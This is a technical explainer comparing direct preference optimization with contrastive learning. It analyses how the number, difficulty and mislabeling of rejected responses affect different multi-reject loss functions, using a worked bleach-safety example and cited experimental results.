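# How the number and difficulty of rejected responses shape what preference optimization teaches

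## Preference optimization and contrastive learning in one notation

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already predict text and follow instructions. Developers adjust the model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred to the other. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as the most widely adopted method.

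Contrastive learning, a family of methods older than preference optimization, trains a network, often on images, to tell one matching example (the positive) from others that do not match (the negatives). Researchers in that field have long studied how many negatives to use, how difficult they should be, and what happens when some of them match after all. Anyone choosing rejected responses for a language model faces the same questions. The DPO loss has the same form as the standard contrastive loss with a single negative, so we can use contrastive learning to make predictions about preference optimization. Whether these predictions hold depends on a few differences between the fields.

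### One prompt and four responses

Suppose someone asks a language model, "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my bathroom?" Developers sample four responses, and a judge prefers the first:

- Chosen: "No. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, which can damage your lungs. Use one, rinse well, and then use the other if you need to."
- Reject A: "Yes. Just open a window, because the smell can be strong."
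- Reject B: "No, never combine them. The mixture gives off chlorine, a toxic gas. Stick to one product, and rinse the surface before you switch."
- Reject C: "No. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, which can damage your lungs. Use one, and then use the other if you need to."

Reject A is dangerous, reject B is as good as the chosen response, and reject C leaves out the rinse. The training data marks all three as rejected.

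### The DPO loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Write this probability as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's weights. The field calls the model in this role a policy. Before preference training starts, developers freeze a copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The implicit reward of a response compares the two:

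$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. The implicit reward of every response is zero before training. It becomes positive if training makes the response more likely than it was then, and negative if training makes it less likely.

The word "reward" comes from the method that DPO replaced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known exact solution of that problem:

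$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with high-reward responses scaled up and low-reward ones scaled down. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over every possible response, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. It is very expensive to estimate. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives

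$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

which is the implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

That extra term disappears once rewards enter a comparison. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ as

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

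where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards make the comparison a coin flip, and a gap of 2 makes the better response win about 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with the chosen response as $y^+$, the reject as $y^-$ and the implicit reward in place of $r$:

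$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

Training minimizes its average over the dataset. The quantity in brackets is the reward margin, in this case an implicit one.

At the start of training, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose, for example, that training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −38 and lowers that of reject A from −30 to −36. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.6, so the margin is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.37. With $\beta = 0.5$, the setting in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the same shifts give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.02.

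The margin also determines how much a pair changes the model. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the reject, and $\beta\,\sigma(r_\theta(x,y^-) - r_\theta(x,y^+))$ scales both changes. The $\sigma$ part of this weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.31 at a margin of 0.8 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. It exceeds 0.5 when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, so DPO already concentrates on those pairs, even if no one has selected difficult rejects. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

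### Contrastive learning and InfoNCE

*Contrastive Representation Learning* (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020) explains contrastive learning with images. Two altered copies of a photograph of a dog, made by cropping it and distorting its colors, serve as the anchor and the positive. Other photographs in the same training batch supply $K$ negatives. A network called an encoder turns each picture into a vector, and training moves the anchor's vector towards the positive's and away from the negatives'. Nobody has to label the pictures, because the anchor and the positive are known to match from being made out of the same photograph.

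The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. With a temperature, as in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Now $x$ is the anchor, $y^+$ the positive and $y_1^-, \dots, y_K^-$ the negatives. The score $s$ measures how similar two vectors are, typically by the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in score. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from the $K+1$ options.

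Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that, at the optimum, the exponentiated score is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, which is how much more likely the candidate is with this anchor than in general. This optimum does not depend on the number of negatives. The exponentiated scores do not have to sum to a fixed value, because multiplying them all by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged.

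### The two losses side by side

With one negative, InfoNCE simplifies to $-\log \sigma\big((s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-))/\tau\big)$. If the score $s$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta = 1/\tau$, this is the DPO loss.

| Contrastive learning | Preference optimization |
|---|---|
| Anchor $x$ | Prompt $x$ |
| Positive $y^+$ | Chosen response |
| $K$ negatives $y_i^-$ | Rejected responses (one in DPO) |
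| Encoder | The language model itself |
| Similarity of two vectors | Log-ratio of trained to reference probability |
| Inverse temperature $1/\tau$ | $\beta$ |
| Match known from how the data were made | Preference recorded by a judge |

*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge et al., 2025) writes out this substitution step by step, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban et al., 2026) builds on it to train one model for several competing objectives. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) reaches the same result starting from contrastive learning. Its task is to identify one response from the ideal policy among several from the reference model, and DPO is the case with two responses and an all-or-nothing label. Each additional rejected response adds a term to the denominator, as in the loss that *On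 Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan et al., 2024) introduces for recommender systems.

The algebra is exact, but both derivations also assume that negatives are random draws from the reference model. Rejected responses in real datasets seldom are, because they were selected for scoring badly with a judge, often worse than anything else sampled for the prompt. Contrastive learning results about how the loss behaves on given scores depend only on the algebra, so they apply directly to DPO, while results about what the scores converge to also depend on the random-draw assumption, which most preference data violate.

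### Three differences that limit the analogy

Contrastive learning trains representations, and the scores inside the loss are a means to that end. After training, practitioners commonly discard the last layers of the network and use the encoder's vectors for another task. Van den Oord and colleagues, for example, judged their speech model by how well a simple classifier could recognize speech sounds and speakers from its vectors. In DPO, the scores consist of the probabilities with which the model writes, so a mistake in the scores directly affects the text. If a contrastive learner pushes away a negative that was really a match, some vectors end up in slightly worse places, whereas pushing down reject B in DPO makes the model less likely to give a sound warning about chlorine.

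Contrastive learning and DPO also get their negatives from different places. Contrastive methods often sample them uniformly from the training data, as *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) describes, or take them from the current batch or a store of earlier examples. The equivalent for the bleach question would be using a lentil soup recipe as the rejected response. In DPO, the rejected response answers the same prompt as the chosen one, and often the same model wrote both, so they share vocabulary, facts and sometimes whole sentences. Even an easy rejected response is therefore similar to the chosen one by the standards of contrastive learning.

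The contrast reflects habit and has exceptions. Developers of text-search systems train them using, as negatives, passages that a keyword search returned for the same query, and *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) notes that highly ranked passages without a label may be relevant. Another exception is in the original InfoNCE experiments on speech, where the model's vectors gave 64.6% accuracy at recognizing speech sounds when negatives came from a mixture of speakers. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when van den Oord and colleagues excluded negatives from the anchor's recording, and was 65.2% when every negative came from that recording. In that test, the useful negatives were those that shared the anchor's context. This counts in favor of same-prompt rejects, though it is a single comparison on 100 hours of read speech.

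The last difference is that a policy's probabilities must sum to one, whereas InfoNCE scores can all rise or fall together. Any probability a reject loses therefore goes to other responses. In terms of the implicit reward, the average of $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$ over responses from the reference model always equals one. However, the DPO loss contains only the chosen response and the reject, so it does not determine where the probability goes. In the invented example with $\beta = 0.1$, if the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −40 to −42 and that of reject A falls from −30 to −40, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.0. The margin is again 0.8 and the loss is again 0.37, even though the model has become less likely to give the chosen response. The probability lost by both responses has moved to responses outside the pair.

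*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when a training step pushes one output down, most of the lost probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely. The effect is stronger when the rejected output was already improbable. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the result on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, trained on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between assistant replies. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of chosen responses by 11.90. The most likely output gained 5.85, while the rest of the distribution lost 24.76. Drops of this size may not be typical, because Mouiche and Bahi made five or six passes through the data, compared with two for LLM-jp-4 and one for Index SLM. The fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement, and it depends heavily on how similar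 the chosen and rejected responses are.

### Hard, mislabeled and near-duplicate rejects

A hard reject is difficult to tell from the chosen response, by some stated measure. In contrastive learning the measure usually comes from the encoder itself. Robinson and colleagues call a negative hard if it should be far from the anchor but the encoder currently places it nearby. For text there are at least four candidates: a reward model's score, the probability that the language model gives the response, overlap in wording, and the loss on the pair. A reject can be hard by one of these measures and easy by another, so calling it hard means little unless the measure is named. In the invented numbers, the reference model gives reject A a higher probability than the chosen response (partly because A is shorter), so A is hard by model likelihood. It is easy by reward score, since any competent judge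 would put it far below the others.

A mislabeled reject, such as reject B, is at least as good as the chosen response. B was rejected because the judge had to prefer one response. Contrastive learning has the same problem, called false negatives, but there it arises by chance, when a randomly drawn negative happens to match the anchor. Robinson and colleagues point out that the negatives closest to the anchor are also the most likely to share its label, so searching for hard negatives tends to turn up false ones. The same should hold for rejects if difficulty is measured by reward score, because B's score would be very close to the chosen response's.

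Two responses are near-duplicates if they differ by only a few words or say the same thing in different words. Reject C is the chosen response without "rinse well." Those two words are the only reason to prefer the chosen response, and DPO pushes down nearly the same text in C that it pushes up in the chosen response. Rejects can also be near-duplicates of each other, for example if the model had produced reject A twice with a different remark about the window each time.

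### Why there are rejects to spare

Most of this matters in practice because the way developers now build preference data produces many rejected responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional method, in which developers sample several responses to each prompt from the model in training, score them with a reward model, and keep the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. They commonly sample five responses per prompt, which leaves three unused. Chen, He and colleagues objected to an earlier variant, which paired the best response with a random one from the rest, because the remaining responses and all the scores are "thrown away."

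Current models still follow this pattern. The Index SLM developers sampled responses to writing prompts, scored them with their own reward model, and assembled them into pairs, which became part of a set of more than 100,000 pairs. The LLM-jp-4 developers sampled four responses per prompt and had another language model grade most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, using up to two rejected responses when several tied for last. They kept a prompt only if the best response scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of the two models described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*.

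Suppose the same rules are applied to the bleach question, ignoring length for now, and the judge gives the chosen response and reject B a 9 each, reject C an 8 and reject A a 1. If the random tie-break picks the chosen response, it is paired with A, and B and C are dropped. Without A, the gap would have been one point and the prompt would have yielded no pair. The recipe therefore removes the middle of each group, and it also removes whole prompts whose responses are close in score, which is where rejects that are hard by reward score are found. By then, the developers have already paid to generate and grade the responses they leave out.

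## Choosing a loss for one chosen response and several rejected ones

Training on the responses that best-versus-worst pairing leaves out requires a loss that takes several rejected responses at once. Researchers have proposed several such losses, and all those below reduce to DPO when there is only one rejected response. With more than one, the losses differ in how strongly they push down the probability of each, so a rejected response that dominates training under one loss can have almost no effect under another.

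### Deriving the softmax loss from a ranking model

The Bradley-Terry model behind DPO covers only pairs. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to rankings of any length by building them from the top. A judge first picks the best response in the group, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each reward, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $n$ responses in the order $y_{(1)}, \dots, y_{(n)}$, the probability of the whole ranking is

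$$P(y_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(n)} \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r(x,y_{(j)})}}{\sum_{l=j}^{n} e^{r(x,y_{(l)})}}$$

A group with one chosen response and $K$ rejects contains less information than this, because nobody has put the rejects in order. Chen and colleagues, who developed the softmax loss for recommender systems under the name Softmax-DPO (S-DPO), therefore add up the probabilities of every ranking that has the chosen response first. All these rankings share the same first factor. The other factors make up a Plackett-Luce model of the rejects alone, whose probabilities sum to one over all possible orders. Only the first factor survives:

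$$P(y^+ \text{ first} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{r(x,y_i^-)}}$$

The remaining steps are the same as for DPO, and $Z(x)$ cancels again. Writing $r^+$ for the implicit reward of the chosen response and $r_i$ for that of reject $i$, the negative logarithm is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{r_i - r^+}\Big)$$

This is InfoNCE with the log-ratio as the score.

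### Why the softmax loss concentrates on hard rejects

The derivative of the loss with respect to $r_i$ shows how hard training pushes on each reject:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r^+} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

A training step pushes down the log-probability of reject $i$ with strength $\beta w_i$, where $w_i$ is the downward weight, and pushes up that of the chosen response with strength $\beta$ times the sum of the weights. Within a group, the weight is proportional to the exponential of the reject's implicit reward, so a reject whose implicit reward is one unit higher than another's is pushed down about 2.7 times as strongly. The loss therefore puts more weight on hard rejects even if nobody has selected them. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) call this "smooth hard-negative mining" in *GroupDPO*.

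In the bleach example, the implicit rewards partway through training might be 0 for the chosen response, 0 for reject B (the good answer that lost), −1 for reject C (the one without the rinse) and −3 for reject A (the dangerous one). With $\beta = 0.1$, C's log-probability has fallen by 10 since training began and A's by 30. The exponentials of these rewards are 1 for the chosen response, 1 for B, 0.37 for C and 0.05 for A, which add up to 2.42. Dividing each reject's exponential by this sum gives downward weights of 0.41 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.02 for A.

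The loss now pushes rejected response A down a twentieth as hard as B, which makes sense if A no longer needs to be pushed down. But the loss doesn't include a judge's scores, so it can't distinguish a rejected response that remains likely because the model keeps making a real mistake from one that remains likely because it is a good answer.

A reject is hard here if training has not yet pushed it down relative to the chosen response, or equivalently, if the DPO loss on that pair is still high. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so all three rejects get a weight of 0.25, however dangerous A is. The weights separate only as training moves some rejects further than others. A reject can be very likely and still have a low implicit reward, because the reference model gave it an even higher probability. Chen and colleagues' description of hard negatives as those the recommender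 is more likely to output is therefore true only if the reference model gives all the candidates about the same probability.

### Averaging the rejects, or averaging the pairs

A simpler option is to compare the chosen response with the average reject. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, call this direct multi-preference optimization (DMPO). Its mean-margin loss and downward weight are

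$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = -\log \sigma\big(r^+ - \bar r\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{K}\,\sigma\big(\bar r - r^+\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average implicit reward of the rejects. Every reject gets the same weight, which Bai and colleagues present as an advantage because the model learns from the negatives more uniformly. In the bleach example the average is −1.33 and each reject gets 0.07.

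The equal split has two drawbacks. First, training keeps pushing down rejects that are already very unlikely, which is the case where *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* found the worst side effects on the rest of the distribution. Second, an easy reject can stop the model from learning from the hard ones. Without A in the group, B and C would get 0.19 each. With A at −3 they get 0.07 each, and if A fell to −30 they would get almost nothing, because the average reject would be far below the chosen response even though B and C had not moved. The same drop in A would only raise B's softmax weight from 0.41 to 0.42.

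The all-pairs loss avoids this by computing the DPO loss separately for each reject and averaging the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r^+ - r_i\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{K}\,\sigma\big(r_i - r^+\big)$$

The weights in the example are 0.17, 0.09 and 0.02. Hard rejects still get more weight than easy ones, but each weight depends only on that reject and the chosen response, and none can exceed $1/K$. This cap matters when a reject scores far above the chosen response. If B's implicit reward rose to 3, its weight would be 0.93 under the softmax loss, 0.32 under all-pairs and 0.14 under mean-margin. Since B is a good answer, the cap would limit the harm from training against it. If B were a dangerous answer that the model had come to favor, the softmax loss would be the better choice.

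Leng and colleagues point out that the all-pairs gradient equals the average DPO gradient for a pair drawn at random from the group. A developer who already pairs the chosen response with a random reject would therefore keep the same objective and only remove noise by switching to all-pairs. Switching to the softmax loss would also change the emphasis.

Another argument against the mean-margin loss is that, unlike the softmax and pairwise losses, it is not based on a statistical ranking model such as Plackett-Luce. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) call it ad hoc for that reason in *Mult-DPO*. In the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of one response winning the group rather than another depend only on those two responses' rewards. Comparing the winner with each loser separately therefore recovers the same rewards as the softmax loss, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

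### Using the order among the rejects

Sometimes the judge has scored every response, so an order among the rejects is available. The full ranking loss uses it by taking the negative logarithm of the entire Plackett-Luce product. Each reject then gets a downward push from every pick it lost, and an upward push from the pick it won. For the response ranked $m$-th,

$$w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p^{(j)} - 1$$

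where $p^{(j)}$ is the model's probability of picking that response at step $j$. If the judge ranks B above C and C above A, the weights in the example become 0.12, 0.29 and 0.17. Most of the pressure on B has gone, and the easiest reject by implicit reward gets more than eight times its softmax weight.

A weight can also be negative, in which case training makes the reject more likely. At the start, with all implicit rewards at zero, B's weight is −0.42, C's is 0.08 and A's is 1.08. Making B more likely happens to be good. But suppose all the rejects recommended mixing the two products, and the highest-ranked of them at least told the user to open a window. The full ranking loss would at first make that answer more likely, because it is less harmful than the others. This is a problem for anyone who wants the model to refuse all such advice. *HPS* (2025) likewise criticizes Plackett-Luce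 methods for handling harmful content poorly, and proposes a loss that rejects every dispreferred response instead of ranking them.

But the order among rejected responses is information. Leaving out the rinse is a much smaller fault than recommending chlorine gas, and a loss that treats both only as rejects doesn't capture that difference. And the upward push on a response disappears once the model ranks it far enough above the worse ones, as B's weight of 0.12 shows.

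Experiments by Zhu and colleagues give the reply some support. They trained a recommender on film ratings, first with two levels of preference and then with four. With four levels, its score rose from 0.0650 to 0.0732, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how near the top of a five-item list the right films appear. However, the levels below the top included films that users had rated above 3 out of 5, so a lot of the added information was about how much users liked the films they rated well.

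In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and compared a strict full ranking loss with a tie-aware loss, which leaves tied solutions unranked. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a solution is either right or wrong, so any ranking among the wrong ones is arbitrary. The strict loss reached 88.8% accuracy and the tie-aware loss 92.4%. On the harder MATH-500, they reached 82.3% and 87.4%. When solutions are only right or wrong, the tie-aware loss is the softmax loss averaged over the correct solutions, so these results favor softmax over full ranking when the rejected responses have no true order.

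On APPS, a set of programming problems, the fraction of hidden tests a program passes gives a real order. The tie-aware loss kept that order and reached 72.9%, compared with 68.8% for the strict ranking. That gain cannot come mainly from the order among rejected responses, because only 17.8% of the problems had three or more distinct levels among the eight programs sampled from the starting model. This suggests that developers should use an order where the judge's scores clearly differ and drop it where they tie. None of these experiments involved harmful answers, so the objection remains unanswered for the cases that motivate it.

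### Several chosen responses at once

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, take a different route. They regard full rankings as expensive, hard to obtain and liable to make training brittle, so they split each group into a chosen set and a rejected set. Their method, MPO, maximizes the probability that a single pick from the whole group lands in the chosen set:

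$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{chosen}} e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{\sum_{y \in \text{group}} e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}$$

With one chosen response, this is the softmax loss, with the same weights on the rejected responses. With several, the upward push on each chosen response is also proportional to the exponential of its implicit reward, so most of the push goes to the one whose implicit reward is already highest. The loss can fall even if training does little to raise the others.

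For the bleach question, the advantage is that B could move to the chosen set, but C could move too, depending on the threshold. The weighted version of MPO treats every response that scores above the group's average as chosen. The judge's scores of 9, 9, 8 and 1 average 6.75, so C would be included, and the model would learn to give C's answer, which leaves out the rinse.

The weighted version also adds a bonus to each implicit reward, proportional to the response's distance from the average score. A is furthest from the average, at 5.75 points. With an illustrative multiplier of 0.5, its downward weight rises from 0.02 to 0.11. The softmax loss gives little weight to rejected responses whose implicit rewards are already low. The bonus partly offsets this, so training keeps pushing down the response that the judge scored lowest.

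| Loss | Downward weight on reject $i$ | B (at 0) | C (at −1) | A (at −3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, or MPO with one chosen response | $e^{r_i} / (e^{r^+} + \sum_j e^{r_j})$ | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| All-pairs | $\sigma(r_i - r^+)/K$ | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Mean-margin | $\sigma(\bar r - r^+)/K$ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Full ranking (B, C, A) | $\sum_{j \le m} p^{(j)} - 1$ | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

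The totals equal the upward push on the chosen response, and they differ slightly from the sums of the weights because of rounding. They vary by almost a factor of three across losses, so changing the loss also changes the size of the update. A fair comparison requires tuning the other settings separately for each loss.

### β as an inverse temperature

The constant $\beta$ sits inside every implicit reward, so it also affects how a loss divides its push. Under the softmax loss, the share of the total downward weight that falls on reject $i$ is

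$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{j} \big(\pi_\theta(y_j^- \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j^- \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, studied the same expression for images, with the exponentiated similarity $e^{s/\tau}$ in place of the probability ratio raised to the power $\beta$. They showed that lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes the loss push mainly against the negatives nearest the anchor. With a very low $\tau$ it pushes against only the nearest one or two, and with an infinite $\tau$ it weights all negatives equally. Since $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\tau$, a large $\beta$ acts like a low temperature.

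In the bleach example, the rejects' log-probabilities have changed by 0, −10 and −30. With these held fixed, the shares for B, C and A are:

| $\beta$ | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Wang and Liu also trained models at the two extremes. In the zero-temperature limit, the model learned nothing useful. With equal weights, it did clearly worse than with the ordinary loss, but keeping only the nearest negatives made it competitive. The emphasis on hard negatives can therefore come from either the loss or the choice of data. If this carries over to preference optimization, a developer who has already selected hard rejects has less need for the softmax loss, and using both may put too much weight on those rejects.

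A low temperature has a drawback, because the nearest negatives are also the most likely to be false negatives. Wang and Liu found that models trained at low temperatures pushed images of the same kind of thing further apart, and *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning (2022)* proposes adjusting the temperature during training because no fixed value achieves both aims. The same problem occurs with Reject B at $\beta = 0.5$, which receives nearly all of the downward push even though it is a good answer.

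The parallel with contrastive learning is looser than it looks from the algebra. Cosine similarities stay between −1 and 1, whereas log-ratios start at zero and are unbounded. The shares are therefore equal at the start of training whatever $\beta$ is, and they sharpen as the log-ratios spread out, as they would if the temperature were gradually lowered.

The other reason is that $\beta$ also controls how far the model moves from the reference model. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 5 with three rejects per prompt. Low values reduced accuracy and the proportion of valid answers, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the model losing what it had learned in earlier training. Very high values kept the model from learning the preferences, and the team chose 1. Zhu and colleagues also found that the best value lay between the extremes, and that it varied between datasets. These sweeps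 help in choosing $\beta$, but they cannot show how much the division among rejects matters, because the distance from the reference model changed at the same time.

### How much the choice of loss matters

In recommender systems, the softmax loss clearly outperforms mean-margin. Zhu and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each method on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On the same zero-to-one score as before, softmax reached 0.0762 on book recommendations and mean-margin 0.0586, with standard errors of at most 0.0035. On films, softmax reached 0.0592 and mean-margin 0.0461.

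The evidence for choosing softmax over all-pairs is weaker. Chen and colleagues compared them using three rejected responses per prompt, measuring how often the model picked the right item out of 21. Softmax was more accurate by less than one percentage point on music and on books. On films, its accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 49.5% for all-pairs, but the test set was a tenth of 943 users, so the gap is about three people.

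For general-purpose assistants, the losses perform much alike. Leng and colleagues trained three open models on groups with equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, sixteen responses in all for the two smaller models and eight for the largest. These are the average scores across benchmarks in math, reasoning, coding and instruction following:

| Model | Mean-margin | MPO | All-pairs | Softmax |
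|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.0 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 57.5 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 58.4 |

No loss wins throughout, and softmax comes first on the smallest model and last on the 7B one.

The data may explain why the two fields disagree. Recommender rejects are mostly random items from a catalog, so a few hard ones are mixed with many easy ones, and a loss that finds the hard ones can help a lot. Leng and colleagues rejected the responses with the lowest reward scores in each group and discarded prompts where the chosen and rejected scores overlapped. This removed the hardest rejects by reward score, which left the losses much less reason to behave differently. All four losses also included an extra term that directly raises the probability of the chosen responses. In a separate experiment on math problems, with responses sampled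 from the model being trained, average scores ranged from 46.6 to 47.6 with that term and from 44.1 (softmax) to 46.6 (mean-margin) without it.

Differences in compute are a weak reason to prefer one loss over another. Chen and colleagues cite as an advantage of softmax that it processes $K+1$ responses per prompt, while splitting the group into pairs requires processing $2K$ because every pair repeats the chosen response. But Leng and colleagues show that any of these group losses can run without holding the whole group in memory, by first computing each response's weight and then training on one response at a time with those weights fixed.

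## Deciding how many rejected responses to use

After choosing a loss, a developer has to decide on $K$, the number of rejected responses to train on for each prompt. Contrastive learning researchers face a similar choice about negatives, and have long disagreed about whether there can be too many. In preference optimization, the first few extra rejected responses usually help and later ones add little. The exception is the mean-margin loss, which performed clearly worse in one set of experiments as rejected responses were added.

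### Why more negatives might help or hurt

The argument for using many negatives comes from noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical method that fits a model by training it to tell real data from random noise. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* that adding noise samples, which serve as the negatives, provably lowers the variance of the fitted parameters. The proof assumes that the real data come from a known family of distributions. Under that assumption, the only drawback of extra negatives is the added computing time.

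Arora and colleagues then showed how extra negatives could make an encoder less useful. They assume examples come from hidden classes, such as "dog." The anchor and the positive are two random members of one class, while the negatives come from every class, including the anchor's. With $N$ equally common classes, each negative has a $1/N$ chance of sharing the anchor's class. In such a class collision, the encoder has to score one random dog above another, and on average it cannot do better than chance.

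Collisions can also lead training to favor a worse encoder if it scatters the members of each class less widely, because the loss from collisions grows with that scatter. With $K$ negatives and $N$ classes, the weight on this loss is roughly $K/N$ when $K$ is much smaller than $N$. In experiments on Wikipedia sentences and small photographs, Arora and colleagues found that adding negatives stopped helping after a point.

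But too few negatives also cause a problem. Suppose there are 40 classes and an encoder wrongly merges them into 20 pairs. With one negative, there is only a 5% chance that it comes from the anchor's merged pair and exposes the mistake. With 20 negatives, the chance is 64%. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, call this benefit coverage and weigh it against collisions. They derive an upper bound on the error of a classifier that uses the encoder's vectors. The bound is the contrastive loss, minus the probability of a collision, multiplied by a factor proportional to

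$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1}{(1 - 1/N)^K}$$

The first fraction falls as the negatives cover more classes, and the second rises as collisions become more likely. The product is smallest at $K = 1/(\log N - \log(N-1))$, which is very close to $N$, so the rule of thumb is to use about as many negatives as there are classes.

Ash and colleagues tested this on sentences from up to 3,029 Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a class. They varied the number of negatives separately from the batch size, because earlier experiments had usually increased both together. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives, reached a peak, and then declined slowly. The best number of negatives was higher when there were more articles. Removing the collisions raised accuracy by 1.5% with 200 articles and 1,000 negatives, which supports the explanation but suggests that collisions reduce accuracy only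 slightly. The theory fit images less well. On photographs of house numbers, with positives drawn from the anchor's class, the number of negatives made almost no difference.

Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt In Contrastive Learning?*, object that an upper bound on the error can get worse while the error itself does not. They show that, with unlimited data and equally common classes that do not overlap, the encoder that minimizes the contrastive loss maps every member of a class to the same vector and spaces the classes evenly. This encoder is the same for every $K$, so extra negatives cannot hurt. Collisions still add to the loss but do not change which encoder is best.

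For classes of unequal size, Awasthi and colleagues only conjecture that extra negatives do no harm. In 22 of their 28 simulated cases, the error fell throughout as $K$ rose, and they suspect that numerical imprecision explains the other six. They also trained encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy rose steadily from 1 negative to 512, although by the rule of thumb, the best number would have been near 10.

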